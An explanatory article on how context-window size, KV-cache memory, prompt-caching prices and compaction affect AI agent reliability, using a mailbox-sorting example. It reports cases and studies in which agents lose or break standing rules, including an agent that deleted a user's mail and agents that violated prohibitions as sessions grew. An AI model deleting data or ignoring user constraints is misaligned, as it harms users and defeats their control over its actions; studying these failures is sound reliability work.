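# AI agent reliability and its cost in memory and computation: long contexts, compaction and lost instructions

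## What are an agent, its context window and compaction?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. People use agents for writing and debugging code, research, office work and chores on a computer. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, opens the file, runs the search or sends the email, then passes the result back to the model as text.

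A language model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call. A long job soon produces more than that, so the harness has to shorten the record of the work as it goes, which may remove a fact the agent needs later or a rule the user set. A larger limit postpones the problem but takes more memory and computation. It therefore makes little sense to assess an agent's reliability without also considering the memory and computation it uses.

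Suppose a user with 20,000 unsorted emails gives an agent one request: "Sort my mail into folders, and ask before deleting anything." The harness offers the model four tools, which are functions for listing, reading, moving and deleting messages. "Ask before deleting anything" is a standing instruction, meaning a rule that applies for the whole session, from the first email to the last.

### The agent loop

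Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share the same core design, according to Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*. For the mailbox, the cycle runs like this:

1. The harness builds the input. It begins with the system prompt, a fixed block of text in which the agent's developer sets out the model's role and operating rules. Descriptions of the four tools go in as well, each with a name, a purpose and the details a request must contain. The user's message comes last.
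2. The harness sends this input to the model. Software on the provider's side cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. The model then produces its output one token at a time.
3. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read messages 1 to 50". The model has no access to the mailbox and can only produce the request.
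4. The harness carries out the request and appends the result, in this case the text of fifty emails, to everything it has sent so far.
5. The harness calls the model again with the longer input. The next output might be a request to move twelve newsletters into a folder, and the harness goes back to step 4.
6. When an output contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and waits for a reply.

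Bolin warns that after a single message from the user, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back.

In step 5, the harness has to send the first fifty emails again with the second fifty, and again with the third, because the model keeps no record of earlier calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programs that call the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the program always sends the full conversation. According to the guide, developers can also insert replies that Claude never produced. The model receives these in the same form as real replies, so if a harness rewrites the history, the model has only the rewritten version to work from in the next call.

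Providers have begun to offer to store the conversation. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which let a program send only the new messages; a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI has a comparable option. Codex did not use it when Bolin wrote, mainly so that each request would be self-contained and customers who forbid data retention could use the agent too. Both options move the record to the provider's computers without giving the model a memory of its own.

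The repetition adds up quickly. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so an email of 300 to 400 words takes roughly 500 tokens and a batch of fifty takes 25,000. After 36 batches, the agent has gone through 1,800 emails, or 900,000 tokens. By then the model has received the first batch 36 times, the second 35 times and so on, and the 36 inputs total 16.65 million tokens. Bolin concedes that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation with a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. They can reuse these results as long as the new input begins exactly as the old one did.

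### What fills the window

The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists everything that counts toward it: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, every message so far, every tool result, image and document, and the model's reply, including the reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. Anthropic's older models dropped this reasoning from the history after each turn, but most of its newer ones keep it by default, so it continues to take up space.

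These items differ greatly in size. The instruction "Ask before deleting anything" is fewer than ten tokens long. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex's system prompt is several hundred lines long, and in the mailbox example the emails soon take up far more space than that.

The leading developers have settled on context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, although their prices differ. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives up to one million, and the comparison site AI Toolbox reports 1,048,576 for the larger Gemini 4 Argon. These models date from late summer and autumn 2026, and developers release new top models quickly. OpenAI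 had already introduced GPT-6.2 Astra by November, as Mint reported in *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*.

The same model can also have different context windows in different products. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens for developers who call it from their own programs, but 500,000 in Anthropic's chat application. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so one million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

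At 500 tokens each, the mailbox's 20,000 emails come to ten million tokens, ten times what the window holds. Models also get worse at finding and using information as the input grows, even when it all fits in the window. Engineers call this context rot.

### The window, files on disk and training

The information an agent "knows" or "remembers" can be in three places that work very differently, but people often don't say which one they mean.

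What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The weights hold general knowledge, such as what an invoice looks like or how newsletters tend to begin. They don't change during a session, and the knowledge in them ends at a fixed date, which for GPT-6 Astra is April 30, 2026. The training data presumably didn't include the user's private mail, and it certainly didn't include the request to sort that mail.

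Files on disk can hold far more than any context window, and they outlast the session. This outside storage includes the mailbox itself, the session transcript (which agents often save in full), and any notes the agent writes, such as a list of folders with the sort of mail that belongs in each. A file has no effect on the model until the harness or a tool call copies its text into the input.

Of the three, only the window holds the details of the job when the model produces its next output. Anthropic compares it to "working memory". If the rule about deleting is in a file on disk but hasn't been copied into the window, the model will produce its next tool call as though the user had never written the rule.

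### Compaction

Compaction means replacing an agent's history with something shorter, by summarising it or dropping parts of it, so that the work can continue. The harness usually starts it shortly before the window is full. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the default trigger as 90% of the window in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Tirmazi and colleagues give 95% as an example from commercial agents. Each later compaction starts from the shortened version, so whatever one round drops is missing from all the later ones unless the agent fetches it again. With a million-token window and a 90% trigger, the mailbox agent would compact for the first time after about 1,800 emails, and at least eleven times before it reached the end.

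Whether the instruction "ask before deleting anything" survives eleven rounds of compaction depends on how the harness is built. Inspect's summary method keeps the system prompt and the original input unchanged and condenses what came after. A rule in the user's opening request would therefore survive, but one added halfway through would survive only if the summary included it. One user ran into this danger in February 2026, when an agent began deleting mail from her inbox.

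The full transcript is usually still on disk, so the harness could write a fresh summary from it before each call, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, at Claude Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5. At about 65 output tokens a second, the writing alone takes some 26 minutes. Reusing stored computation could reduce the $8 but not the $5. Spending $13 and about half an hour on every request is too much for most purposes, so deployed agents carry the compacted version forward even though it leaves out some of the history.

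### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently an agent completes its task and keeps to its instructions when the task is repeated. The definition has three parts, and an agent can do well on one of them while failing another.

The most obvious part of reliability is finishing the task. All 20,000 emails should end up in sensible folders, including the ones the agent reached after its ninth or tenth compaction. An agent that forgets its folder scheme halfway through and invents a second one has not finished, even if it reports success at the end.

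Doing a task correctly every time is harder than doing it correctly once. Language models usually produce somewhat different output when given the same input twice, and a small early difference can change the rest of a long job. Suppose the agent tidies each day's new mail and gets it right 90% of the time, with each day independent of the others. The chance of getting through a working month of twenty days without an error is then about 12%. Users would get little warning of this from a test that runs each task once and reports 90% success.

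Reliability also includes following instructions. If an agent told to ask before deleting emails files every email correctly but deletes forty old invoices without asking, it has finished the task but broken the rule. To follow an instruction, the agent must still have it in the context window after each compaction (retention) and must act on it (compliance). Failures of retention and compliance need different remedies, because restoring a lost instruction doesn't help an agent that ignored the instruction while it was still in the window.

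Every way of raising reliability uses memory or computation, but the amounts differ greatly. Keeping the instructions appears to need the least. A harness can copy them unchanged into the context after every compaction, which is called pinning, and 200 words of standing instructions would occupy about 300 tokens, or 0.03% of a million-token window. A longer context needs more, because the model has to process every additional token and the provider has to hold the results in memory. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra, and raises the output price by half, once a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. Three attempts at the same job cost about three times as much as one, not counting the work of deciding which attempt to trust. Prices differ most between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens, while Haiku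 5.5 starts at $0.10. These are prices to customers and only roughly indicate the hardware used. A user who moves the mailbox job from the cheaper model to the more expensive one could pay up to eighty times as much for each token, and the rule about deleting would still be lost if the harness dropped it.

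## Why does a longer context need more memory and computation?

A language model produces each token by comparing its current position with every token already in the context window. As the context grows, the chip makes more comparisons and keeps more intermediate results in memory. Memory use and most of the computation grow in proportion to the number of tokens, but part of the computation for reading the input grows with the square of that number.

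### Attention

Inside the model, each token takes the form of a vector, which is a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose design Meta has made public, uses 8,192 numbers per token and passes them through 80 layers of calculation, each of which adjusts them. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the model is looking for at that point, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value holds the information itself. The calculation then has three steps:

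1. The chip multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far. The resulting score is high where query and key match well.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, where q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of these vectors:

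weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × vᵢ

When the mailbox agent writes a request to delete a message, the instruction "ask before deleting anything" can affect that request only through this calculation.

Each layer runs the calculation in parallel in many units called attention heads. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads per layer, and each uses vectors of 128 numbers. Eight heads share each set of keys and values, so a layer produces only eight sets per token.

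### The size of the KV cache

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so the server computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It doesn't store the queries, because the model needs each one only when it computes it. Without the cache, a model writing a 1,000-token reply to a 100,000-token input would have to reprocess the whole input for each token of the reply. As Raschka notes, the cache saves computation by using more memory.

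The amount of memory follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The head dimension is the length of each vector, and models commonly store each number in two bytes. Denneman, in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, works this out for Llama 3.1 70B:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

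A text file stores a token of English, about four characters, in about four bytes. The KV cache uses about 80,000 times as much memory for the same token. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context that Llama 3.1 supports, the cache reaches 43 GB. At one million tokens, the same design would need 328 GB.

Using a smaller model reduces this memory by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of weights. Raschka calculates that Qwen3 8B needs 144 KiB per token, 45% of the figure for Llama, although Qwen has only about a ninth as many weights.

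The cache normally has to fit in high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive memory mounted beside the chip's processor. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for this work, has 80 GB of it. *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers* (Kiyawat and Skadron, 2026) reports that the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama fill 140 GB. The model therefore needs two H100s for its weights and a third for one conversation at full length. The paper puts the full-length cache at 34 GB, while the formula gives 43 GB, but the number of chips is the same. Newer chips have more memory, but even one with four times as much as the H100 would be too small for the million-token cache, even without the weights.

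OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of layers or heads in their models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for GPT-6 or Claude. These models' caches may be much smaller per token than Llama's, because some newer designs store the keys and values in compressed form.

### Prefill and decode

A model call has two phases, and a long context slows them down for different reasons.

In prefill, the model reads the input and fills the cache. The chip can process many tokens at once, so the limit is how much arithmetic it can do. Part of the work is multiplying each token's numbers by the model's weights, which takes about 140 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 70B, however long the input is. Attention also compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so the hundred-thousandth token requires a hundred thousand comparisons in each head. An input of n tokens requires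 n(n+1)/2 comparisons in each head, so doubling the input roughly quadruples them.

The quadratic growth of attention matters little for short inputs. Across all of Llama's heads and layers, comparing one token with another and adding in that other token's value takes about 2.6 million operations (4 × 8,192 × 80). Attention therefore accounts for less than half of the prefill computation until the input reaches about 107,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes more than nine times as much computation as everything else, and the whole prefill takes about 54 times as much as it does at 100,000 tokens.

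During decoding, the model produces its output one token at a time, and for every token the chip must read the weights and the entire cache from memory. Kiyawat and Skadron estimate that decoding involves only about half an operation per byte read, roughly 600 times too little to keep an H100 busy, and that the chip spends more than 70% of its decoding time waiting for memory. They are arguing for a new kind of memory server, and they take the 70% figure from studies proposing similar hardware, including one of their own. The exact share will vary with the workload, but the basic imbalance between memory reads and arithmetic is not disputed.

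A server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second from memory. Reading Llama's weights takes it about 5 milliseconds, so it can produce at most about 190 tokens a second for a single user with a short context. If that user's context held a million tokens, reading the cache would add 12 milliseconds to every token and reduce the rate to fewer than 60 tokens a second.

Decode has also become a larger part of the work. Kiyawat and Skadron cite a median output of 100 to 200 tokens in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023, but by 2025 models that reason before answering routinely produced 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each token adds to the cache and makes the next one slightly slower to generate.

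### Fewer users per chip

A server's users can all share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own KV cache, except for any opening text it shares with others. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of users a set of chips can serve at once.

The eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, of which 500 GB remain once the weights are loaded. Ignoring the working space the software needs, this is enough for 186 conversations of 8,192 tokens, 11 of 131,072 tokens, or only one of a million tokens.

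Long contexts reduce the server's total output about as much as they reduce the number of conversations it can hold. When its memory is full, the server reads nearly all of it once per decoding round, which takes about 23 or 24 milliseconds whatever the mix of conversations. Each round produces one token per conversation, so the server generates about 480 tokens a second for the 11 long conversations and about 7,800 for the 186 short ones. Denneman writes that data scientists and system architects often lower the maximum context length for this reason, and he treats the choice between a few users with long contexts and many with short ones as a business decision.

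Customers see these costs only indirectly, through prices. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge five times as much for an output token as for an input token for their top models, probably because decoding is inefficient. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, most of its recent models cost the same per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, but the small Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. OpenAI similarly adds a surcharge for long requests to GPT-6 Astra. Even where Anthropic's price is flat, long requests may cost the company more per token, and it may be averaging that cost across its customers.

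### The price of a 200-call session

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls to the model, and each call adds 4,000 tokens to the history. The first input has 4,000 tokens, the second 8,000 and the last 800,000, so the session fits in a million-token window. Because the harness sends the whole history each time, the model receives

4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 80.4 million input tokens

At Claude Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million tokens, this comes to $804 if the provider computes everything from scratch. The model's ordinary output is billed on top of that, but its cost is the same in all the variants that follow.

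Suppose the harness compacts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. This happens after calls 50, 95, 140 and 185, and the total input falls to 21 million tokens, or $210. Each of the four summaries needs an extra call that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000. At $50 per million output tokens, these calls add $12, for a total of $222. On these figures, compaction cuts the cost by almost three quarters.

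### Prompt caching

However, providers rarely recompute everything for each call. In the session above, all but the last 4,000 tokens of each input match the previous input, so the provider can keep the KV cache between calls and reuse it. Providers call this prompt caching. According to OpenAI's guide, the cache holds the keys and values, not the text.

The match has to be exact because, in every layer after the first, a token's key and value depend on the text before it. If a harness changes one word near the beginning, the stored keys and values for everything after that word can't be reused, even though the later text is the same.

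Caching also saves time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, published when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the company's best model, reported that the first token of a reply to a 100,000-token prompt arrived after 11.5 seconds without caching and 2.4 seconds with it.

Providers charge a little more than the normal input price to store tokens in a cache and much less to reuse them. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens for ordinary input, $10 for input written to the cache, $0.20 for input read from it and $40 for output. The price of reading cached input has dropped much faster than the others. It was $1 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1, while ordinary input was $10 for both. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that OpenAI cut its cached input price by 60%, to $0.40, when it replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2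 Astra in November.

At the Fable 5.2 prices, the session without compaction costs about $24, with $8 for storing 0.8 million tokens and about $16 for reusing 79.6 million. With compaction, the agent spends about $13 to store 0.88 million tokens and reuse 20.1 million, plus just over $3 on the four summary calls.

| Model and billing | No compaction | Compaction at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, without caching | $804 | $222 |
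| Claude Fable 5.2, without caching | $643 | $178 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with caching | $24 | $16 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), with caching | $167 | $36 |

Compaction saves $465 on Fable 5.2 without caching, but $8 with it. The saving with caching is far larger on GPT-6 Astra, because cached prices also double under OpenAI's September price list once a request passes 272,000 tokens. Whether it pays to shorten the history depends heavily on the provider's prices, which have changed several times in a few months.

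### When compaction pays for itself

After a compaction, the provider can reuse only what comes before the summary, such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and has to process the summary from scratch. On Fable 5.2, one compaction from 200,000 to 20,000 tokens costs about $1.04, most of it for writing the summary. Each later call then reuses 180,000 fewer tokens and costs 3.6 cents less, so the compaction takes 29 calls to pay for itself. In the example session, the last compaction comes only 15 calls before the end and loses money. Without caching, the same compaction would pay for itself within two calls.

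Writing the summaries also takes time. At the 65 tokens a second that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, a 20,000-token summary takes about five minutes, so the four summaries would delay the session by about 20 minutes.

Small deletions can be worse value than a full summary. If a harness removes one 4,000-token tool result from the start of a 400,000-token history, the provider has to process and store the remaining 396,000 tokens again. That costs $3.96, while the deletion makes each later call less than a tenth of a cent cheaper, so the agent would have to make almost 5,000 more calls to break even. A harness that edits the early history should therefore remove a lot at once. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, advises users to save compaction for natural breaks between tasks. It also warns that changing models mid-session means computing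 the entire request again, since each model has its own cache.

The cached figures in the table apply only if the agent never pauses for long. By default, Anthropic keeps a cache entry for five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the mailbox agent asks permission to delete something and the user takes ten minutes to reply, the entry expires. With 800,000 tokens in the history, the next call then costs about $8 instead of 20 cents, so an agent that obeys the rule about asking can cost noticeably more to run than one that ignores it. Developers can pay for an hour of storage instead, which would raise the price of the uncompacted session from $24 to about $29. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its recent models.

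Most real workloads probably save less than the example. Its uncompacted session reads 99% of its input from the cache, while Kiyawat and Skadron cite reuse rates of 50 to 90% for commercial services and 75 to 95% where several agents work together.

Prompt caching saves most of the prefill work, but it doesn't shrink the cache or speed up decoding. At Llama's 327,680 bytes per token, the history at the end of the session would occupy 262 GB. The server would have to keep it all in fast memory during each call and read all of it for every token of the reply, even though the customer pays only 16 cents to reuse it.

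## Does a larger context window make an agent more reliable?

With a larger context window, the harness compacts less often. If compaction started when the window was 90% full, the mailbox agent would compact at least 55 times while working through 20,000 emails with a 200,000-token window, and at least 11 times with a million-token window. If, for illustration, each compaction had a 2% chance of losing the rule about deleting, the rule would survive the whole job about 80% of the time with the larger window and 33% with the smaller one. Between compactions, the model also works from the user's exact words and the emails themselves rather than a summary.

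Keeping a rule in the context seems to matter. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents built on seven models a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something it prohibited. None of the models broke the policy in 27 attempts each while its full text was still in the context. But these sessions were short. The "long" context Chen used to test whether length alone would cause violations had 5,900 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window.

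In *The State of Context Engineering* (2026), Breunig, who writes about building software on language models, recalls that at the end of 2024 developers hoped large windows would let them put everything in the context and leave the model to work out what mattered. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered a window of ten million tokens, roughly the size of the whole mailbox, but it never caught on. The approach depended on models using long inputs as effectively as short ones, and researchers had already found that they didn't.

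### Context rot

Early work on context rot studied how a fact's position in the input affects a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave this position effect its name in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). In their main experiment, as described in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), they gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document with the answer. They also had models look up a value in a long list of key-value pairs. Accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle, and no model did equally well at every position.

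*HELMET* (2024) extended this to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did worse with facts at the very beginning than with facts in the middle. This suggests that an agent may miss the user's standing instructions, which are usually near the beginning.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how input length alone affects 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They kept both the same while varying the amount of irrelevant text, using eight input lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the hidden sentence. The sentence's position made no notable difference in this test, so the weakness in the middle of long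 inputs had largely disappeared.

Decoys, sentences that were similar to the answer but wrong, reduced accuracy. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the decoys included advice from a college professor. Four decoys reduced accuracy more than one did, and the loss grew as the input got longer. A mailbox contains many decoys of this kind, including near-identical invoices. Chroma works on retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing the limits of long contexts, but it published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

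The attention calculation suggests one cause. For each query the weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes a share. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and each of n irrelevant tokens has a score of 0:

weight of the relevant token = e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + n)

This gives 96% with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. Real models combine many attention heads, and training can widen the gap between the scores, so the decline may be less steep.

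But dilution can't be the whole explanation. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated finding information from using it. They took short problems in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made a perfect copy for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. When the task was to add three numbers from a list of fifty, its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% with only about 7,000 tokens.

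Du and colleagues report that adding filler to the input lowered performance by 13.9% to 85% across five models. Performance also fell when the filler was only blank spaces, and even when the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler. The likely cause in that last case is the greater distance between the facts and the question.

The paper's headline range overstates the problem for the stronger models of the time. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini lost more than 7 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini gained 6 points on one. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but the paper gives identical figures for two of its other tasks, which suggests a copying error in its results.

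### Frontier models at a million tokens

The best models of 2026 do much better, at least at finding things. Developers often report scores on MRCR v2, a test in which the model reads a long conversation with several similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to one of them. In the eight-needle version, the model might have to reproduce the fifth of eight poems about rain. This test is more like working in a mailbox than a search for one odd sentence is, because the model has to tell similar items apart.

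*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, found large differences among models that all advertised a million-token window. Later figures come from the vendor CodingFleet, OpenAI, and the website All Things How, which reports Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's scores are for inputs of 256,000 and one million tokens, while OpenAI's are for ranges of 256,000 to 512,000 and 512,000 to one million, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

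| Model | Shorter inputs (from 256,000 tokens) | Longest inputs (up to one million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% | All Things How |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | All Things How |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | OpenAI |
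| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% | OpenAI |

Between early spring and September 2026, the best score in the table for the longest inputs rose from about 78% to 96.3%. On this test, most of the older decline has disappeared in the strongest model. The remaining errors would still add up over a long job. At 96.3% accuracy per lookup, an agent doing 20 independent lookups would get every one right only about 47% of the time.

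The result for GPT-6 Astra also comes from OpenAI, which used its own test, and the company's table gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists ProgramBench as its only long-context test. Readers therefore can't use these documents to compare the two companies' newer models.

Progress has not been steady either. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same million-token window as Opus 4.6, but scored less than half as high on MRCR at full length. It still did better on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, scoring 64.3% against 53.4% for Opus 4.6. A developer could not have predicted either change from the window size, and one who relied on MRCR alone could have chosen the weaker coding agent.

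### Combining facts and obeying old rules

MRCR tests whether a model can find one passage, but many jobs require it to combine facts from all over the input. GraphWalks tests this with a long list of links in a network. The model must start at one point and follow links outward, and those links may be far apart in the text. According to CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on this search at a million tokens, compared with 74.0% on MRCR. On a simpler task, listing the points that link directly to a given one, GPT-5.5 scored 58.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.0%.

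Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger network, so a low score at a million tokens partly reflects a harder problem. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include a GraphWalks result. The model's reasoning over long inputs may have improved as much as its retrieval, but we can't tell from its MRCR score.

Obeying an old rule is different again, because the current request may contain nothing that refers to it. Gamage (2026) tested this in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, using a scripted session where an agent investigated a failing web application. In the second turn, the agent read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including the incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the agent had to write a detailed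 report, which a program checked against the rules. In some sessions, Gamage also added about 10,000 tokens of text describing 20 tools that the agent didn't need.

Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it always included the required incident number. Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron Super also broke prohibitions more often than requirements, but Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials. Gamage tested 12 models but had results for individual rules over time for only these four.

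The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, so the rules were still well inside the models' windows. Failures increased with the number of tokens, and the number of turns had no measurable effect of its own. For two other models, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length and attributed 62% to 100% of the added failures to the content of the original descriptions.

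It is unclear how far this applies to more serious rules. Models have a strong habit of using bullet points in long reports, and Mistral broke the ban in about a quarter of cases at turn 5. The model may also have been imitating its own earlier replies, since every reply with an incident number or bullet points adds another example to the context. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether bans on harmful actions weaken at the same rate. "Ask before deleting anything" is partly a prohibition, so the finding is a reason for concern about the mailbox agent, but it can't be used to estimate how often that agent would fail.

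Chen's agents never broke a visible rule, but the rules concerned actions such as sending email, and the contexts were shorter. Neither study tested a rule several hundred thousand tokens back, as an early instruction would be late in a million-token session. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a new user message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It says GPT-6 Astra keeps track of them better, but its announcement gives no figure for the improvement.

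A long history can also make an agent repeat itself. In a 2025 article, Breunig quotes Google's developers on an agent that played Pokémon using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a window of more than a million tokens. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The developers called this anecdotal, and newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.

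Old mistakes also stay in the context. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers from Microsoft and Salesforce split the information in test questions across several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 98.1 to 64.1. The models tried to answer before they had all the information and later relied on their own wrong answers, which were still in the conversation. A larger window would have kept those answers for longer.

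### The effective window

A model's effective window is the longest input at which it still does a particular task well enough. It can be much shorter than the advertised window. Llama 3.1 accepts 131,072 tokens, but Breunig cites a study by the software company Databricks in which the largest version's answers began to get worse at around 32,000.

The effective window depends on the task and on how many errors the user can accept. On MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol scores at least 90% on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, but less on longer ones. A user who accepts 70% can use the whole million tokens. GPT-5.5 scores below 70% at full length on both GraphWalks tasks.

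Gamage estimates the turn at which a model's compliance with rules falls below 50%. The estimate is 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5, although Mistral's could plausibly be from 5 to 17. A 50% standard is far too low for many real rules. An agent that asked before only half of its deletions would not be safe to use on a mailbox, so the effective window for that purpose would be shorter.

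A larger window therefore lets the mailbox agent keep more text and rely on fewer summaries. The exact wording of an email from 800,000 tokens ago is still in the window, and one of the strongest current models will probably find it. This helps with jobs that depend on looking things up, and it can justify the extra memory. It helps much less with work that combines hundreds of emails, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask before deleting the next one. An agent with a large window also doesn't have to fill it, because the harness can compact well before that point.

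When an agent breaks a rule, the software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends checking what was in its context just before the decision. If the rule was missing, a larger window might have kept it there. If the rule was present and the agent broke it anyway, a larger window would not have helped, but a shorter context might have.

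## What is lost when the context window overflows?

When the history no longer fits in the context window, the harness can stop, cut the oldest turns, clear old tool results or write a summary. Each option removes different information.

An agent that stops when its context window is full keeps its record intact but leaves the job unfinished. With a million-token window, the mailbox agent would stop after fewer than 2,000 of the 20,000 emails.

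Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI, offers the other three. Its trimming method keeps the system prompt, the user's original request and, by default, the latest 80% of the conversation. With this method, the mailbox agent would lose its record of how it had sorted the earliest mail. Inspect's editing method keeps the outline of the conversation but removes the reasoning from older turns first, then the results of all but the three most recent tool calls. The model still receives its old request to read messages 1 to 50, but not the emails.

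Most agents eventually write a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex and Google's Gemini CLI rely on summaries alone, while Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also clear old tool results.

### How agents summarise

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents usually compact when the window is 90% to 95% full. Some agents start earlier. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reports on traffic recorded between several agents and their models with the window set to 200,000 tokens. Claude Code compacted at about 168,000 tokens (84%) and Codex at about 145,000 (73%).

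At that point the harness sends the model the history with a request for a summary. OpenCode's prompt lists what to include: the work done so far, the current step, the files involved, the next steps, the user's lasting requests and constraints, and important technical decisions. Once the model has written the summary, the harness starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 summary prompts and found that most list decisions and next steps.

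Some agents keep part of the history as well. Codex keeps the user's most recent messages, up to a token limit. Pi, another coding agent, keeps the last 20,000 tokens, as Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness Engineering*.

Agents also differ in how they treat an earlier summary. Pi gives the old summary to the model, which merges in the new events. Inspect leaves the old summary unchanged and summarises only what came after it. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

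The full log usually stays on disk, where a researcher can check what the agent was missing, but the agent can't read it without a tool.

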